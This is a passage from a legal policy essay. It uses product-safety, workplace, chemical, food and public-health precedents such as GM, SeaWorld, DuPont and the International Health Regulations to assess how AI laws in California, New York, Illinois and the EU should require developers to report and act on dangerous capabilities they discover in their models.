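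The split verdict suggests why a specific duty is useful, although juries do not give reasons. For wire fraud, prosecutors had to prove a scheme to obtain money or property by deception, while for the reporting offense they had to prove that the men had reportable information and willfully withheld it from the CPSC. The case was unusually clear, with a video, a test and two executives who had seen the evidence themselves. Even so, almost thirteen years passed between the video and the prison sentences.

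Prosecutors still use the offense against companies. In April 2026, a court fined Royal Sovereign International $8 million for willfully failing to report defective air conditioners and ordered it to pay victims $395,786, according to Peters & Peters' *Royal Sovereign International Inc. fined for wilfully failing to report* (2026). Some legislators also want higher civil penalties. The *CAP Act One Pager* (2026), a bill summary from the Office of Senator Welch, argues that higher penalties would lead companies to invest more in safety. It cites a $16.875 million penalty over treadmills that injured more than 70 people, which was nearly the maximum the CPSC could have obtained.

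### Vehicle defects and the General Motors ignition switch

Carmakers have had a stronger duty since 1974, when Congress amended the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act. A manufacturer that learns of a defect and decides in good faith that it is related to safety must notify the car's owners and the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Regulations give the manufacturer five working days to notify NHTSA. It must then remedy the defect without charge by repairing the car, replacing it, or refunding the price less depreciation. NHTSA can order a recall if the manufacturer refuses, but the manufacturer must act even without an order.

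Its weakness is that it begins with a decision by the company. For more than a decade, General Motors (GM) did not make that decision about the ignition switch in the Chevrolet Cobalt, the Saturn Ion and several other small cars. The switch turned too easily, so a heavy key ring or a knock from the driver's knee could move it out of the "run" position. The engine then stalled, the driver lost power steering, and the airbags would not inflate in a crash.

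GM engineers first saw the ignition switch problem in 2001, while testing the Ion before its launch. By 2005, customers were reporting that their Cobalts stalled on the road. GM considered several fixes, rejected them partly because of cost, and sent dealers a bulletin that suggested removing heavy items from key rings. Anton Valukas, a lawyer GM hired to investigate, concluded in 2014 that GM's staff had treated the stalling as a matter of customer convenience. They had not understood that turning off the ignition also turned off the airbags. A Wisconsin state trooper made that connection in 2007, after investigating a fatal crash.

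In 2006, the GM engineer responsible for the ignition switch quietly approved a stronger version but kept the old part number. For years afterward, GM's investigators could not work out why older Cobalts had a problem that newer ones did not.

GM later admitted that some of its staff knew by about the spring of 2012 that the switch had a safety defect. The law gave GM five working days to report the defect, but GM took almost two years. The recall began in February 2014 and grew to about 2.6 million cars. GM's compensation fund accepted claims for 124 deaths.

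NHTSA fined GM $35 million, which was the maximum at the time and roughly two hours of the company's revenue. In 2015, GM agreed to forfeit $900 million under a deferred prosecution agreement covering wire fraud and concealing the defect from NHTSA. Prosecutors did not charge any employees. Congress raised the maximum civil fine to $105 million later that year.

The strongest of the American duties was in force the whole time and did not prevent these deaths. In an earlier case against GM, a court had held in 1983 that a manufacturer also has to act when it *should* have determined that its cars were defective. But that rule only helps once someone outside the company has discovered the problem. The test in section 15, which does not cover cars, would have been harder to avoid, because reports of engines stalling at speed reasonably support the conclusion that a car could be hazardous, whichever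 department handles them.

A developer could make the same mistake by filing its pathogen results under "model quality" or "known limitations". The trigger in an AI law should therefore depend on the model's capabilities and the evidence, not on how the company categorizes the problem.

### Corrective action under EU law

The EU's General Product Safety Regulation (2023/988), which has applied since December 13, 2024, combines an objective trigger with a duty to fix the product. The duty applies when a manufacturer considers, or has reason to believe from the information it holds, that a product it has put on the market is dangerous. The manufacturer must then immediately take the corrective measures needed to make the product comply, including withdrawal or recall where appropriate. It must also immediately inform consumers and the national authorities.

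A product is dangerous unless, in foreseeable use, it presents no risk or only minimal risks that are acceptable given a high level of consumer protection. A product can meet this definition even if nobody has identified a defect or been injured. In a recall, the company must normally offer consumers a free choice between at least two of repair, replacement and refund.

Under a rule modeled on section 15, the developer in the pathogen case could have reported in March and left the model running until the agency reached a view. A rule modeled on the EU regulation would have required the developer to restrict the model at once, even if it had reported promptly.

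The EU rule also has drawbacks. It doesn't say how many days a company has to act, and a company may disagree in good faith with the authorities about which measures are necessary. Each member state sets its own penalties, so the same delay can bring a heavier penalty in one country than in another. The regulation is too new for its enforcement record to show much, although the directive it replaced contained similar duties. The redraft in the previous section is close to the EU rule but adds a deadline and a minimum response.

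### Duties to warn and recall after sale

The common law also has something to say about dangers that a seller discovers later, although only a victim can enforce these duties. Section 10 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability, which the American Law Institute published in 1998, makes a seller liable for harm caused by its failure to warn after a sale if a reasonable seller would have warned. A reasonable seller would do so if all four of these conditions hold:

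- it knows, or reasonably should know, that the product poses a substantial risk of harm
- it can identify the people to warn and can reasonably assume that they are unaware of the risk
- it can communicate the warning effectively, and those people can act on it
- the risk is great enough to justify the burden of warning

The duty can apply even if the product was not defective when the company sold it. Not every state accepts it.

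The duty to recall in section 11 is much narrower. A seller is liable for failing to recall a product only if a government directive specifically requires the recall, or the seller has volunteered to do it, and the seller then fails to act reasonably. The drafters thought that recalls were too expensive for courts to impose case by case and that agencies were better placed to weigh the costs. If courts could impose them, every safety improvement might oblige a manufacturer to take back its older models. Awkwardly, a company that carries out a voluntary recall badly can be liable, even though it would not have been liable under this section if it had never started the recall.

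Under Section 11, an order to withdraw a model could expose the developer to private claims if it carried out the order carelessly and somebody was hurt. A legislature that does not want to allow such claims should expressly exclude them in its AI statute.

### Software that changes after release

The reporting half of these laws suits AI well. A developer can report a test result as easily as a manufacturer can report a broken handle, and the 24-hour rule, the short investigation period and the protection against treating a report as an admission would need little change. But an AI rule has to give much more weight to tests, because the CPSC often learns of a hazard from a pattern of complaints, while the first real-world sign that a model helps people make pathogens might be an outbreak.

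Corrective action is often easier for software. A manufacturer of physical goods has to find its customers and persuade them to return a product or bring it in for repair. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can restrict it for everyone in an afternoon, so the cost argument behind section 11 is weak. But a quick fix may not work. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States to strengthen the controls on Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, and sent out the remedy as a software update. Four months later, NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the remedy was adequate, partly because updated cars had crashed. A law for AI should require the developer to test the remedy as well as install it.

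Unlike a carmaker, a developer that has published its model's weights cannot recall the copies, and people who want the dangerous function have no reason to install a safer version. The duty would have to focus on what the developer still controls, such as further downloads, its own hosted service and the information it gives the authorities.

Warnings are also less useful against deliberate misuse. Product safety law relies on the owner of a faulty dehumidifier wanting to avoid a fire. In the pathogen case, the users of most concern may want to cause harm, and a detailed public notice would advertise the model to them. A confidential report to an authority, combined with a restriction on the model, would be safer. Public warnings still make sense where the users themselves are at risk, for example from a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice.

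The idea of a defect fits AI models poorly. A model that explains laboratory methods may be working exactly as its developer intended, and the same ability helps students and vaccine researchers. Under the CPSC's reasoning about knives, the developer could argue that the model has no defect. Neither the trigger for an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death nor the EU's definition of a dangerous product requires a defect, so both avoid this argument. Existing product safety statutes still may not cover AI models. The US Act covers an "article" that people buy or use, a term that fits an online service awkwardly, and the EU regulation protects consumers, while a pathogen threatens everybody.

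Finally, a recall notice can identify the affected products by model number and manufacture date, but an AI model may change several times between the test and the deadline. The EU regulation partly addresses this by treating some digital modifications as substantial enough to require a new safety assessment. An AI statute would need to go further and attach the duty to the dangerous capability, so that the duty continues through each new version until the developer has evidence that the danger is gone. Otherwise, a developer could release a slightly different model in April and argue that the March results applied to a product it no longer offered.

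## Precedents in public health and workplace law

Laws on workplaces, chemicals, food and infectious disease apply when there is a hazard, whether or not anyone has found a defect in a product. Their wording is very open-ended because their drafters could not list every danger in advance. Their record shows how far authorities can enforce such wording.

### The general duty clause

Under the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) writes detailed standards for particular workplace hazards. The Act also contains a "general duty clause", which requires every employer to keep its workplace free from recognized hazards that are likely to kill or seriously harm its employees. OSHA (2003) explains that it uses the clause only where no standard applies. It must then prove four things:

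1. A condition or activity in the workplace exposed employees to a hazard.
2. The employer or its industry recognized the hazard.
3. The hazard was causing death or serious physical harm, or was likely to.
4. There was a feasible way to eliminate the hazard or materially reduce it.

An employer can violate the clause even if nobody has been hurt, and it cannot plead ignorance of a danger that the rest of its industry recognizes. Under the fourth element, courts have read the clause to cover only hazards that an employer can prevent, so employers are not liable for every accident.

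The best-known test of the clause followed the death of the trainer Dawn Brancheau at SeaWorld's park in Orlando, Florida, on February 24, 2010. During a show, a killer whale called Tilikum pulled her off a shallow platform into the pool. Tilikum had already killed a trainer at a Canadian marine park in 1991. OSHA had no standard for working with killer whales, so it cited SeaWorld under the general duty clause and proposed a $70,000 penalty for a willful violation. An administrative law judge upheld the citation but found the violation serious rather than willful, and reduced the penalty to $7,000.

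SeaWorld took the case to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, which ruled against the company by two votes to one in *SeaWorld of Florida, LLC v. Perez* (2014). SeaWorld did not dispute that close contact with the whales could kill. It argued that its training and safety program had brought the risk under control, so no "recognized" hazard remained.

The majority treated SeaWorld's safety program as evidence that the company recognized the danger. It had banned trainers from swimming with Tilikum, let only an experienced team work near him, and kept guests well back from his pool. Its incident reports described whales that attacked without the expected warning signs or ignored the emergency signals meant to stop them.

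To prove a violation, the government must show that the employer's existing measures were inadequate, not only that another precaution was available. The majority contrasted this case with an earlier one in which the government wanted letter carriers to wear better reflective clothing. The government lost that case because it had not shown that drivers had hit carriers who were wearing the existing clothing, or that the new clothing would have helped.

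Feasibility was easy to prove because, after Brancheau's death, SeaWorld had stopped all performances in the water and made trainers work with Tilikum from a distance or behind a barrier. The government only wanted it to take similar precautions with the other whales. SeaWorld also argued that the clause was too vague to give it fair notice of what to do. The majority replied that the company could have anticipated measures it had already used after earlier incidents.

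An AI developer's test results and safeguards would be equally good evidence that it recognized a danger. That makes an open-ended rule much easier to enforce, but it gives companies a reason to write less down. The problem is smaller if the law also covers dangers the industry recognizes. A developer that kept no records of its model's biological capabilities could still be liable if its competitors were testing for such capabilities and treating them as dangerous.

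### The dissent in *SeaWorld*

Judge Brett Kavanaugh, who now sits on the Supreme Court, thought that OSHA had no authority to decide whether SeaWorld's whale show was too dangerous. He relied on a 1986 decision about Pelron, a chemical company. The commission that hears OSHA disputes held in that case that the normal activities of a dangerous industry are not in themselves a recognized hazard. Kavanaugh argued that contact with whales was as much a part of SeaWorld's business as tackling is of football. OSHA accepted that it could not ban tackling, or speeding in stock car races, and he saw no principled difference between those activities and the whale show. He also doubted that Congress had meant to give OSHA power over sports and entertainment in such vague words.

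The majority read the Pelron decision as protecting employers only from citations for hazards they cannot prevent. SeaWorld had already removed most of the contact and had never claimed that this hurt its profits. The court did not have to address the comparison to football because SeaWorld had not raised it before the commission.

A company's ability to remove a danger does not show whether the danger is essential to what it sells, since a football league could also ban tackling. The majority's better evidence was that SeaWorld's shows had continued without the contact.

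A developer would probably make Kavanaugh's argument about the pathogen results, saying that a general-purpose model has to be good at biology and that this carries some risk. The majority's approach suggests asking whether the developer could block the dangerous help and still offer a useful general-purpose model. If it could, the danger is not intrinsic to the product. A drafter should put this test in the statute, because an agency may otherwise change its interpretation. OSHA proposed a rule in the Federal Register (2025) that would narrow the clause for inherently risky professional activities. *OSHA’s Deregulatory Agenda Takes Shape*, an analysis by the law firm Jenner & Block, traces the proposal to Kavanaugh's dissent. If OSHA adopts the rule, the duty will narrow even though Congress has not amended the statute.

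OSHA does not use the clause much. LHSFNA's *A Guide to OSHA's General Duty Clause*, from a construction industry health and safety fund, reports fewer than 1,000 general duty citations a year, compared with more than 61,000 for breaches of specific standards. It also reports that employers often contest general duty citations because the four elements are difficult to define and prove. The clause covers unusual hazards that no specific standard addresses, and an agency that had only such a clause would struggle to police an industry. It also protects only employees, so it would not help other people threatened by a pathogen.

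### Section 8(e) of the Toxic Substances Control Act

The Toxic Substances Control Act has required companies to report dangerous chemicals since January 1, 1977. Section 8(e) applies to anyone who manufactures, processes or distributes a chemical and obtains information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that the chemical presents a substantial risk of injury to health or the environment. The company must immediately inform the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), unless it actually knows that the agency has already been adequately informed. The standard for reporting closely resembles the one in the Consumer Product Safety Act, but EPA has done more to explain it.

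Under EPA's policy statement in the Federal Register (2003), a substantial risk is one "of considerable concern" because of how serious the effect is and how likely it is to occur. The two factors do not always have equal weight. For cancer, birth defects and other very serious effects, the chemical's presence on the market is enough evidence of exposure. For lesser effects, a company must also consider how many people or animals the chemical is likely to reach. The chemical's economic benefits and the cost of restricting it do not count.

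"Immediately" means within 30 calendar days, except in emergencies, when the company should telephone as soon as it knows. A company should not wait for conclusive proof, and it may have to report preliminary results from an unfinished study.

EPA treats a company as having obtained information once any officer or employee "capable of appreciating the significance" of it has obtained it. In the pathogen case, the 30 days would therefore start when the testers have the information, even if the chief executive does not yet have it. These employees also have a personal duty to report to EPA. A company can relieve them of this duty by setting up an internal reporting procedure. It must then tell them in writing whether it passed their report to EPA and, if it did not, that they may report to EPA themselves. The officers in charge of reporting remain personally liable.

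According to EPA's *Toxic Substances Control Act Section 8(e)*, a set of questions and answers, a company should report a chemical without considering exposure if a swallowed dose of less than 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight kills half the test animals. Between 50 and 500 milligrams, it should consider exposure, and above 500 it does not have to report the result. The company has no duty to search for dangers, but it cannot escape the duty to report by negligently or intentionally avoiding information. Independent laboratories have no duty under section 8(e), so reporting depends on the client that receives their results. The same gap would matter in AI because developers hire outside evaluators.

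### DuPont and PFOA

DuPont used the chemical PFOA from 1951 in connection with its Teflon products at a plant near Parkersburg, West Virginia. PFOA stays in the human body for years. A memorandum on the later settlement, archived by EPA (2013), sets out what the company knew and when:

- In 1981, DuPont had blood data from pregnant workers and their babies. They were the first direct evidence that PFOA crosses the human placenta.
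- By 1987, it understood that drinking water in homes near the plant contained more PFOA than its own guideline allowed. Further tests in 1988 and 1991 confirmed this.
- In 1997, EPA asked for "known toxicological information" about PFOA under the plant's waste permit. DuPont replied but left out the 1981 data.
- On March 6, 2001, EPA received the data from Robert Bilott, a lawyer who had obtained DuPont's documents while suing the company.

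EPA brought its first complaint in July 2004. During settlement talks, DuPont handed over 41 boxes of documents, in which EPA found three more studies that it thought the company should have reported. In December 2005, DuPont agreed to pay $10.25 million and spend another $6.25 million on environmental projects to settle seven alleged violations of section 8(e) and one of the waste permit. DuPont did not admit guilt or liability, according to the Los Angeles Times' *DuPont Settles Charges That It Hid Toxic Risk Data*.

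EPA (2005) called the fine the largest civil administrative penalty it had ever obtained under any federal environmental statute. It was still less than 6 percent of the theoretical maximum. DuPont had held the placenta data for 7,204 days without reporting them, and the law allowed a penalty of up to $25,000 a day, rising to $27,500 in 1997, or almost $184 million for that violation alone.

The memorandum explains why EPA accepted so much less. Its penalty policy reserved the full daily rate for failures to report that had "directly disrupted" the agency's work on a serious risk. DuPont was ready to argue that the human data merely confirmed what EPA knew from animals. If a judge agreed, the maximum would fall to about $6.1 million. EPA also faced a five-year limit on bringing penalty cases. It believed each day of failing to report was a new violation, but if penalties could cover only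 the five years before the complaint, the maximum would be about $16.6 million. DuPont could also argue that the time limit barred the claim altogether.

EPA risked recovering nothing on the drinking water claim because of a different weakness, which was partly its own fault. In 1991, the agency offered companies capped penalties if they searched their files for unreported studies. The program produced several settlements of $1 million. But companies also asked what they had to report about contamination, and EPA suspended that part of its guidance and didn't finish a clearer version until 2003. When EPA later pursued DuPont, the judge said she had "great difficulty" making sense of the program's documents.

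EPA's trouble came from the delay, the penalty rules and its own shifting guidance, and nothing in the memorandum suggests that "substantial risk" was too vague to enforce. A drafter can avoid much of this trouble by making each day of silence a separate violation and starting the limitation period when the authority learns of the danger. The DuPont case had some effect on other companies, which sent EPA significantly more reports after the first complaint. It also gave the agency information that, according to EPA, it later used in orders to protect drinking water.

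But the reporting duty had failed for twenty years. EPA learned of the data because of a private lawsuit, and an AI developer's unreported test results might never come up in one.

### Reportable food

Food companies have a much shorter deadline. Under the U.S. Code's *Reportable food registry*, a company must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) within 24 hours of determining that it has a food with a "reasonable probability" of causing serious adverse health consequences or death in people or animals. The company must also investigate the cause if the contamination may have started there. The FDA can then require it to notify its supplier and customers, who may in turn have to investigate and pass on the warning.

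A food company does not have to report a problem that began in its own plant if it found the problem before the food left and then corrected it or destroyed the food. This exception is sensible because it rewards early testing. An AI rule could similarly excuse a developer that found a dangerous capability before release and removed it, although a regulator might still want to know about the capability.

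The 24 hours begin when the company "determines" that the food is reportable, so a company can delay reporting by failing to reach a conclusion. GM delayed in much the same way with its ignition switches. The FDA has tried to limit such delays, but only through advice. *FDA's Reportable Food Registry*, a summary by the American Pet Products Association, a trade group, explains that a company with a positive test should report within 24 hours even if it does not yet know where the contamination began.

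The registry had an early test in 2010, when a customer of Basic Food Flavors, a Nevada manufacturer, reported salmonella in a flavoring it had bought. FDA inspectors learned that the manufacturer had received positive tests from its own plant in January and had kept shipping for more than three weeks. The recalls covered more than 170 products, and the FDA knew of no illnesses. The registry worked because the customer, as well as the manufacturer, had a duty to report. This is a good argument for requiring AI deployers to report dangers they find in a developer's model.

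### The officer who could have fixed it

Food law also has an unusually strict rule for executives. John Park was president of Acme Markets, a grocery chain with 36,000 employees, 874 stores and 16 warehouses. In April 1970, the FDA wrote to him about rodents in the Philadelphia warehouse. In late 1971, inspectors found rodents in the Baltimore warehouse, and the FDA wrote to him again in January 1972. Park consulted the company's legal vice president, who told him that the head of the Baltimore division was dealing with the problem. In March, inspectors found that conditions had improved, but they still found signs of rodents and some contaminated food.

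Acme pleaded guilty. Park went to trial, where the jury convicted him on five counts, and he was fined $50 for each. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the conviction 6–3 in *United States v. Park* (1975). Prosecutors had to show that Park's position gave him the responsibility and authority to prevent or promptly correct the violation, and that he failed to do so. They did not have to prove that he knew about the contaminated food or had taken part in the violation. According to the majority, executives have a duty to "seek out and remedy" violations, but their primary duty is to set up measures that prevent them.

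An executive can argue that he was powerless to prevent or correct the violation. If he produces evidence of this, the government must prove beyond a reasonable doubt that he had the power. Park said he had delegated sanitation to dependable people and could not have done anything more constructive. But the Philadelphia letter had warned him that his system was failing, and largely the same people were responsible for both warehouses. The majority also remarked that a president might be able to keep 16 warehouses clean even if he could not watch over 874 stores every day.

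Justice Potter Stewart and two other justices dissented. Stewart agreed that an executive could be guilty of a negligent failure, but he objected that the trial judge had never explained this to the jury. The judge had asked only whether Park had a "responsible relation to the situation". Stewart thought this amounted to telling jurors to find Park guilty if they concluded that he was guilty.

His objection matters more now that the penalty can be prison rather than a $250 fine. In 2016, a federal appeals court upheld three-month prison sentences under the same rule for two egg company executives after a salmonella outbreak. Criminal liability without knowledge would be harsh for AI executives, because experts may reasonably disagree about what a biological test of an AI model shows, but not about whether rats belong in a food warehouse. Liability is easier to justify for the chief executive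 in the pathogen case, who had the results and the authority to restrict the model.

The *Park* case also suggests a practical way to prove that the head of a large company knew about a danger. A chief executive who has received a regulator's letter about the danger can no longer rely on having delegated the problem.

### The International Health Regulations

The International Health Regulations bind states rather than companies. Members of the World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, rewrote them in 2005 after the SARS outbreak, replacing a short list of diseases with any event that could spread disease internationally. Under Article 6, which the Council of the EU reproduces, a state must notify WHO of every event that "may constitute" a public health emergency of international concern, even if the state is not sure that it does.

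Annex 2 of the International Health Regulations, part of the full text that WHO (2024) circulated with the latest amendments, shows officials how to decide whether to report an event. A state must report even a single case of smallpox, SARS, polio caused by the wild virus, or human influenza of a new subtype, without further analysis. For other events of potential international concern, including those with an unknown cause, officials answer four questions.

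1. Is the public health impact serious? Officials consider, for example, whether there are many cases or deaths for that place and time, whether treatment is failing, and whether health workers are falling ill.
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected? An unknown cause counts, as does a known disease that is more severe than normal or appears where it has been eliminated.
3. Is there a significant risk of international spread? Similar cases abroad or a patient who has recently traveled would point to one.
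4. Is there a significant risk of restrictions on international travel or trade? Similar events may have led to restrictions before, or the source may be an exported food.

If the answer to any two questions is yes, the state must notify WHO. Otherwise, it does not have to notify yet but must reassess the event as more information arrives. A state that knows too little to answer the questions can consult WHO without making a formal notification.

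The regulations require states to be able to assess urgent reports within 48 hours, and to notify WHO within 24 hours of the assessment. Together, these limits give a state about three days. If WHO hears of an event from another source and asks about it, the state has 24 hours to give an initial reply.

Annex 2 is a good model for decisions under uncertainty because officials do not need to estimate a probability or identify a cause. An unknown cause of illness is a reason to report, even though a company under an ordinary rule might use that uncertainty to justify waiting. An AI rule could work in the same way. The developer in the pathogen case could have said on the first day that the possible harm was serious and that the capability was unexpected. Those two answers would have required it to notify the authority before estimating the likelihood of an attack.

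States have complied unevenly with the International Health Regulations. In late 2019, doctors in Wuhan, China, were treating a cluster of severe pneumonia cases with no known cause. The cluster already seemed both serious and unusual, which are the first two criteria for deciding whether to notify WHO. WHO learned of it on December 31 from a notice on the city health commission's website, not from a notification by China. WHO asked China for verification on January 1, 2020, and received information on January 3, after the 24-hour limit for a reply.

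South Africa followed the regulations when it reported the Omicron variant of the coronavirus to WHO on November 24, 2021, and within days many countries had restricted flights from southern Africa. Those restrictions gave other governments a reason to hesitate to report future outbreaks. The fourth question makes this problem worse, because it requires states to report the events most likely to bring restrictions.

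Some governments lack the means to comply. By the first deadline, in 2012, only about a fifth of states said they had the required capacity to detect and respond to outbreaks. Prompt notification also does not guarantee a prompt response. WHO heard from Guinea about Ebola in March 2014 but did not declare an international emergency until August.

WHO cannot fine a state that fails to report a health threat. States agreed to the 2024 amendments to the International Health Regulations only after disputes over money, equity and compliance. The amendments created a committee to help with implementation, but the committee cannot punish anyone.

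### Where open-ended wording worked

Annex 2 of the International Health Regulations is the most carefully designed of these triggers, yet states have often ignored it. OSHA was able to enforce the much vaguer general duty clause of the Occupational Safety and Health Act against SeaWorld. Precise wording helps people who want to comply, but an authority needs evidence and a penalty to enforce a duty against those who don't.

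In the American cases, much of the evidence came from the companies' own files. SeaWorld's incident reports showed that it recognized the hazard, and DuPont's drinking-water guideline showed that it considered the levels too high. An AI law with an open-ended trigger should therefore require developers to set internal danger thresholds before testing and to record the test results. The authority could then compare a developer's conduct with the developer's own judgment of the risk, and a court would not have to decide in the abstract what "substantial" means.

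Guidance can fill in much of the remaining detail. EPA's toxicity figures give a chemist a usable answer, while the statute still covers chemicals that no one has studied. But the gap in the guidance after 1991 shows the danger of leaving everything to the agency. An AI statute should state that the general duty continues while the agency revises its guidance, and it should list a few findings that a developer must always report, as Annex 2 does with smallpox.

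Open-ended wording worked worst when it let the company or state decide whether its duty had begun. Basic Food Flavors could keep shipping until a customer tested the product, and EPA got DuPont's data only because a plaintiffs' lawyer found it. If the deadline starts when the evidence arrives, as it does under section 8(e), a company can't excuse a delay by saying that nobody had reached a conclusion, but the authority may still never see the evidence.

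## What AI laws already require once a danger is known

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have laws on the most capable AI models. If a company finds a serious danger in its model before anyone is hurt, the three states mostly leave the response to the company's own published policy. The EU requires developers of these models to reduce serious risks but sets no deadline. It will also require developers to fix certain other dangerous AI systems and deployers to stop using them, but not before December 2027.

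### California's SB 53

The developer does not have to report the pathogen results because they fall outside SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident. Yet the legislature seems to have had something like them in mind. The opening findings of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) describe incident reports as a way for the government to respond if "advanced capabilities emerge" that may threaten the public. An earlier version of the bill defined "dangerous capabilities" separately, but legislators merged that definition into the one for catastrophic risk, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Courts must construe the act liberally, but they could hardly treat a test result as harm that has already happened.

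A developer's framework must cover its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its safeguards and its response to incidents. The developer may change the framework, provided it publishes any material change and a justification within 30 days. A developer that received bad results could therefore weaken its promises and justify the change up to 30 days later. It would still be liable for breaking the old version before the change, and it could not make misleading statements about the risk. A drafter could close this gap by providing that a revision does not apply to dangers the developer has already found.

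A dispute in February 2026 showed that it can be hard to hold a company to its framework, because the company can dispute the meaning of a policy it wrote itself. Fortune (2026) reported that a watchdog group had accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without the safeguards that OpenAI's framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI replied that it believed it had complied, and that the relevant language in its framework was ambiguous. The California Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny an investigation.

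The act requires every frontier developer to report a critical safety incident, but the civil penalty of up to $1 million applies only to large frontier developers. A developer with annual revenue of $400 million must therefore report, but faces no penalty under the act if it doesn't. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty.

A report needs to include only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. The developer may send an amended report if it learns more, but it does not have to. The Office of Emergency Services must review each report and can pass reports to other agencies, but SB 53 does not give it the power to order a remedy.

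### New York and Illinois

New York nearly prohibited large developers from releasing a frontier model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The prohibition was in the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025. That version also required developers to report some events because they were evidence of increased risk, even if they had not hurt anyone. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would rewrite it. According to KPMG, New York governors often sign a bill and then have the negotiated changes introduced separately, as "chapter amendments".

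Hochul signed those changes on March 27, 2026 (BillSponsor, *New York Senate Bill 8828*, 2026). They brought the act closer to California's law, applied it to fewer developers, reduced the penalties and postponed enforcement to January 1, 2027 (AI Law Wiki, *New York RAISE Act Amendments*, 2026). They also removed the prohibition on releasing dangerous models. Phillips-Robins and Singer conclude in *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California* (2026) that the two states' laws now differ only in minor but meaningful ways.

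A developer in New York has 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, and the duty also applies if it reasonably believes that one has occurred. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) contrasts this with California, where a developer has 15 days and must report only an incident that has definitely taken place. New York's wording is better because a developer could put off "discovering" an incident, as General Motors did with its defect, but would find it harder to argue that it had no reason to believe one had occurred.

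The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses nearly the same trigger, starting the 72 hours when the developer learns facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. But the act copies California's definition of an incident almost word for word, so the developer with the pathogen results would not have to report them, because no harm has occurred. If harm did occur, the developer would have to report it sooner than in California.

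Illinois adds an annual audit. A large developer must hire an independent auditor with experience in frontier model safety and give it access to unredacted documents. The auditor reports any material departures from the act's requirements, including the requirement to follow the framework, and assesses the company's internal controls. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. New York's legislature had passed a similar requirement, but it was removed during negotiations, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026).

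An auditor reading the developer's files would probably notice that the chief executive had the pathogen results for two months without acting on them. But the audit might come many months after the results. And if the company had promised in its framework only to review such results, the auditor could find that it had kept its promise. Illinois does not require auditors to judge whether the framework or the safeguards are good enough, as the House discussion draft would.

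As of December 2026, California is the only one of the three states whose duties a regulator can enforce. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois act on July 6, 2026, but it does not take effect until January 1, 2027. Its framework and audit requirements begin a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) describes the three laws as an apparently coordinated set, in which California's provides transparency, New York's an oversight office and Illinois's the audit. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks, and also cites bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. Uniform laws are cheaper for companies to follow, but a state that copies this model also copies its main gap, because none of the three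 laws requires a response to a danger that the company's framework does not address.

### The EU's rules for high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for AI systems and AI models. A system is a product that someone can use for a particular purpose, and a model is the component that does the computing inside it. The strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that score loan applicants, screen job candidates, or serve as safety components in regulated products. The Act calls the developer of a system its "provider".

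Article 20 of the EU AI Act is the closest thing in AI law to a general duty to act, and it applies even if no one has been injured. If the developer of a high-risk system has reason to think the system does not comply with the Act, it must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate. It must also tell distributors and, where applicable, deployers. If the developer learns that the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must immediately investigate the causes and inform the authorities.

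The duty to correct applies only when a system breaches the Act. If a system met every requirement but was still dangerous, Article 20 would require the developer only to investigate and report, although an authority could then order a remedy. This gap is probably small, because the Act also requires developers to manage foreseeable risks throughout a system's life, and a developer that failed to address a known danger would usually breach that requirement.

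Deployers have their own duty under Article 26(5). If they have reason to consider that a system, used according to the instructions, may present a risk of this kind, they must inform the developer or distributor and the authorities without undue delay, and they must suspend their use of the system. For example, a bank would have to do this if it had reason to consider that its loan-scoring system, used as instructed, may be rejecting applicants because of their ethnic origin. Because the duty refers to use according to the instructions, a bank that discovered the danger only by using the system in some other way might not have to suspend it. The three state laws place no comparable duty on deployers.

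Under Article 79, a national authority with sufficient reason to think an AI system presents a risk must evaluate it. If the system does not comply with the Act, the authority must require the company to correct, withdraw or recall it within a set period of no more than 15 working days. If the company does not, the authority must take provisional measures to restrict or prohibit the system in its own country. Together, Articles 20 and 79 come close to the combination recommended earlier, in which the company must act without waiting for orders and the authority can settle disagreements about the remedy.

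Reports of serious incidents come later in the chain of events. Under Article 73, the developer of a high-risk system normally has up to 15 days from learning of a serious incident to report it. The limit falls to 10 days for a death and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The developer must then investigate and take corrective action. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes the purpose as an early warning system that lets authorities spot important risks. But an incident counts as serious only if it leads to one of four outcomes, which Freshfields lists in its summary of the draft:

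- a death or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

An incident report can warn authorities about the next accident, and Article 20 has to cover dangers that have not yet caused an accident.

Companies do not have to meet these high-risk duties yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the AI Act in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as loan scoring, and to August 2, 2028 for regulated products, the National Law Review reported. Incident reports under Article 73 depend on the same classification of systems, so in practice most will not be required until those dates either. As a result, no record exists yet of how regulators will interpret "reason to consider", or how quickly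 a company must act to have acted "immediately".

Even once they apply, these rules will not cover the pathogen case, because the developer released a general-purpose model and answering questions about biology is not on the list of high-risk uses.

### The EU's rules for frontier models

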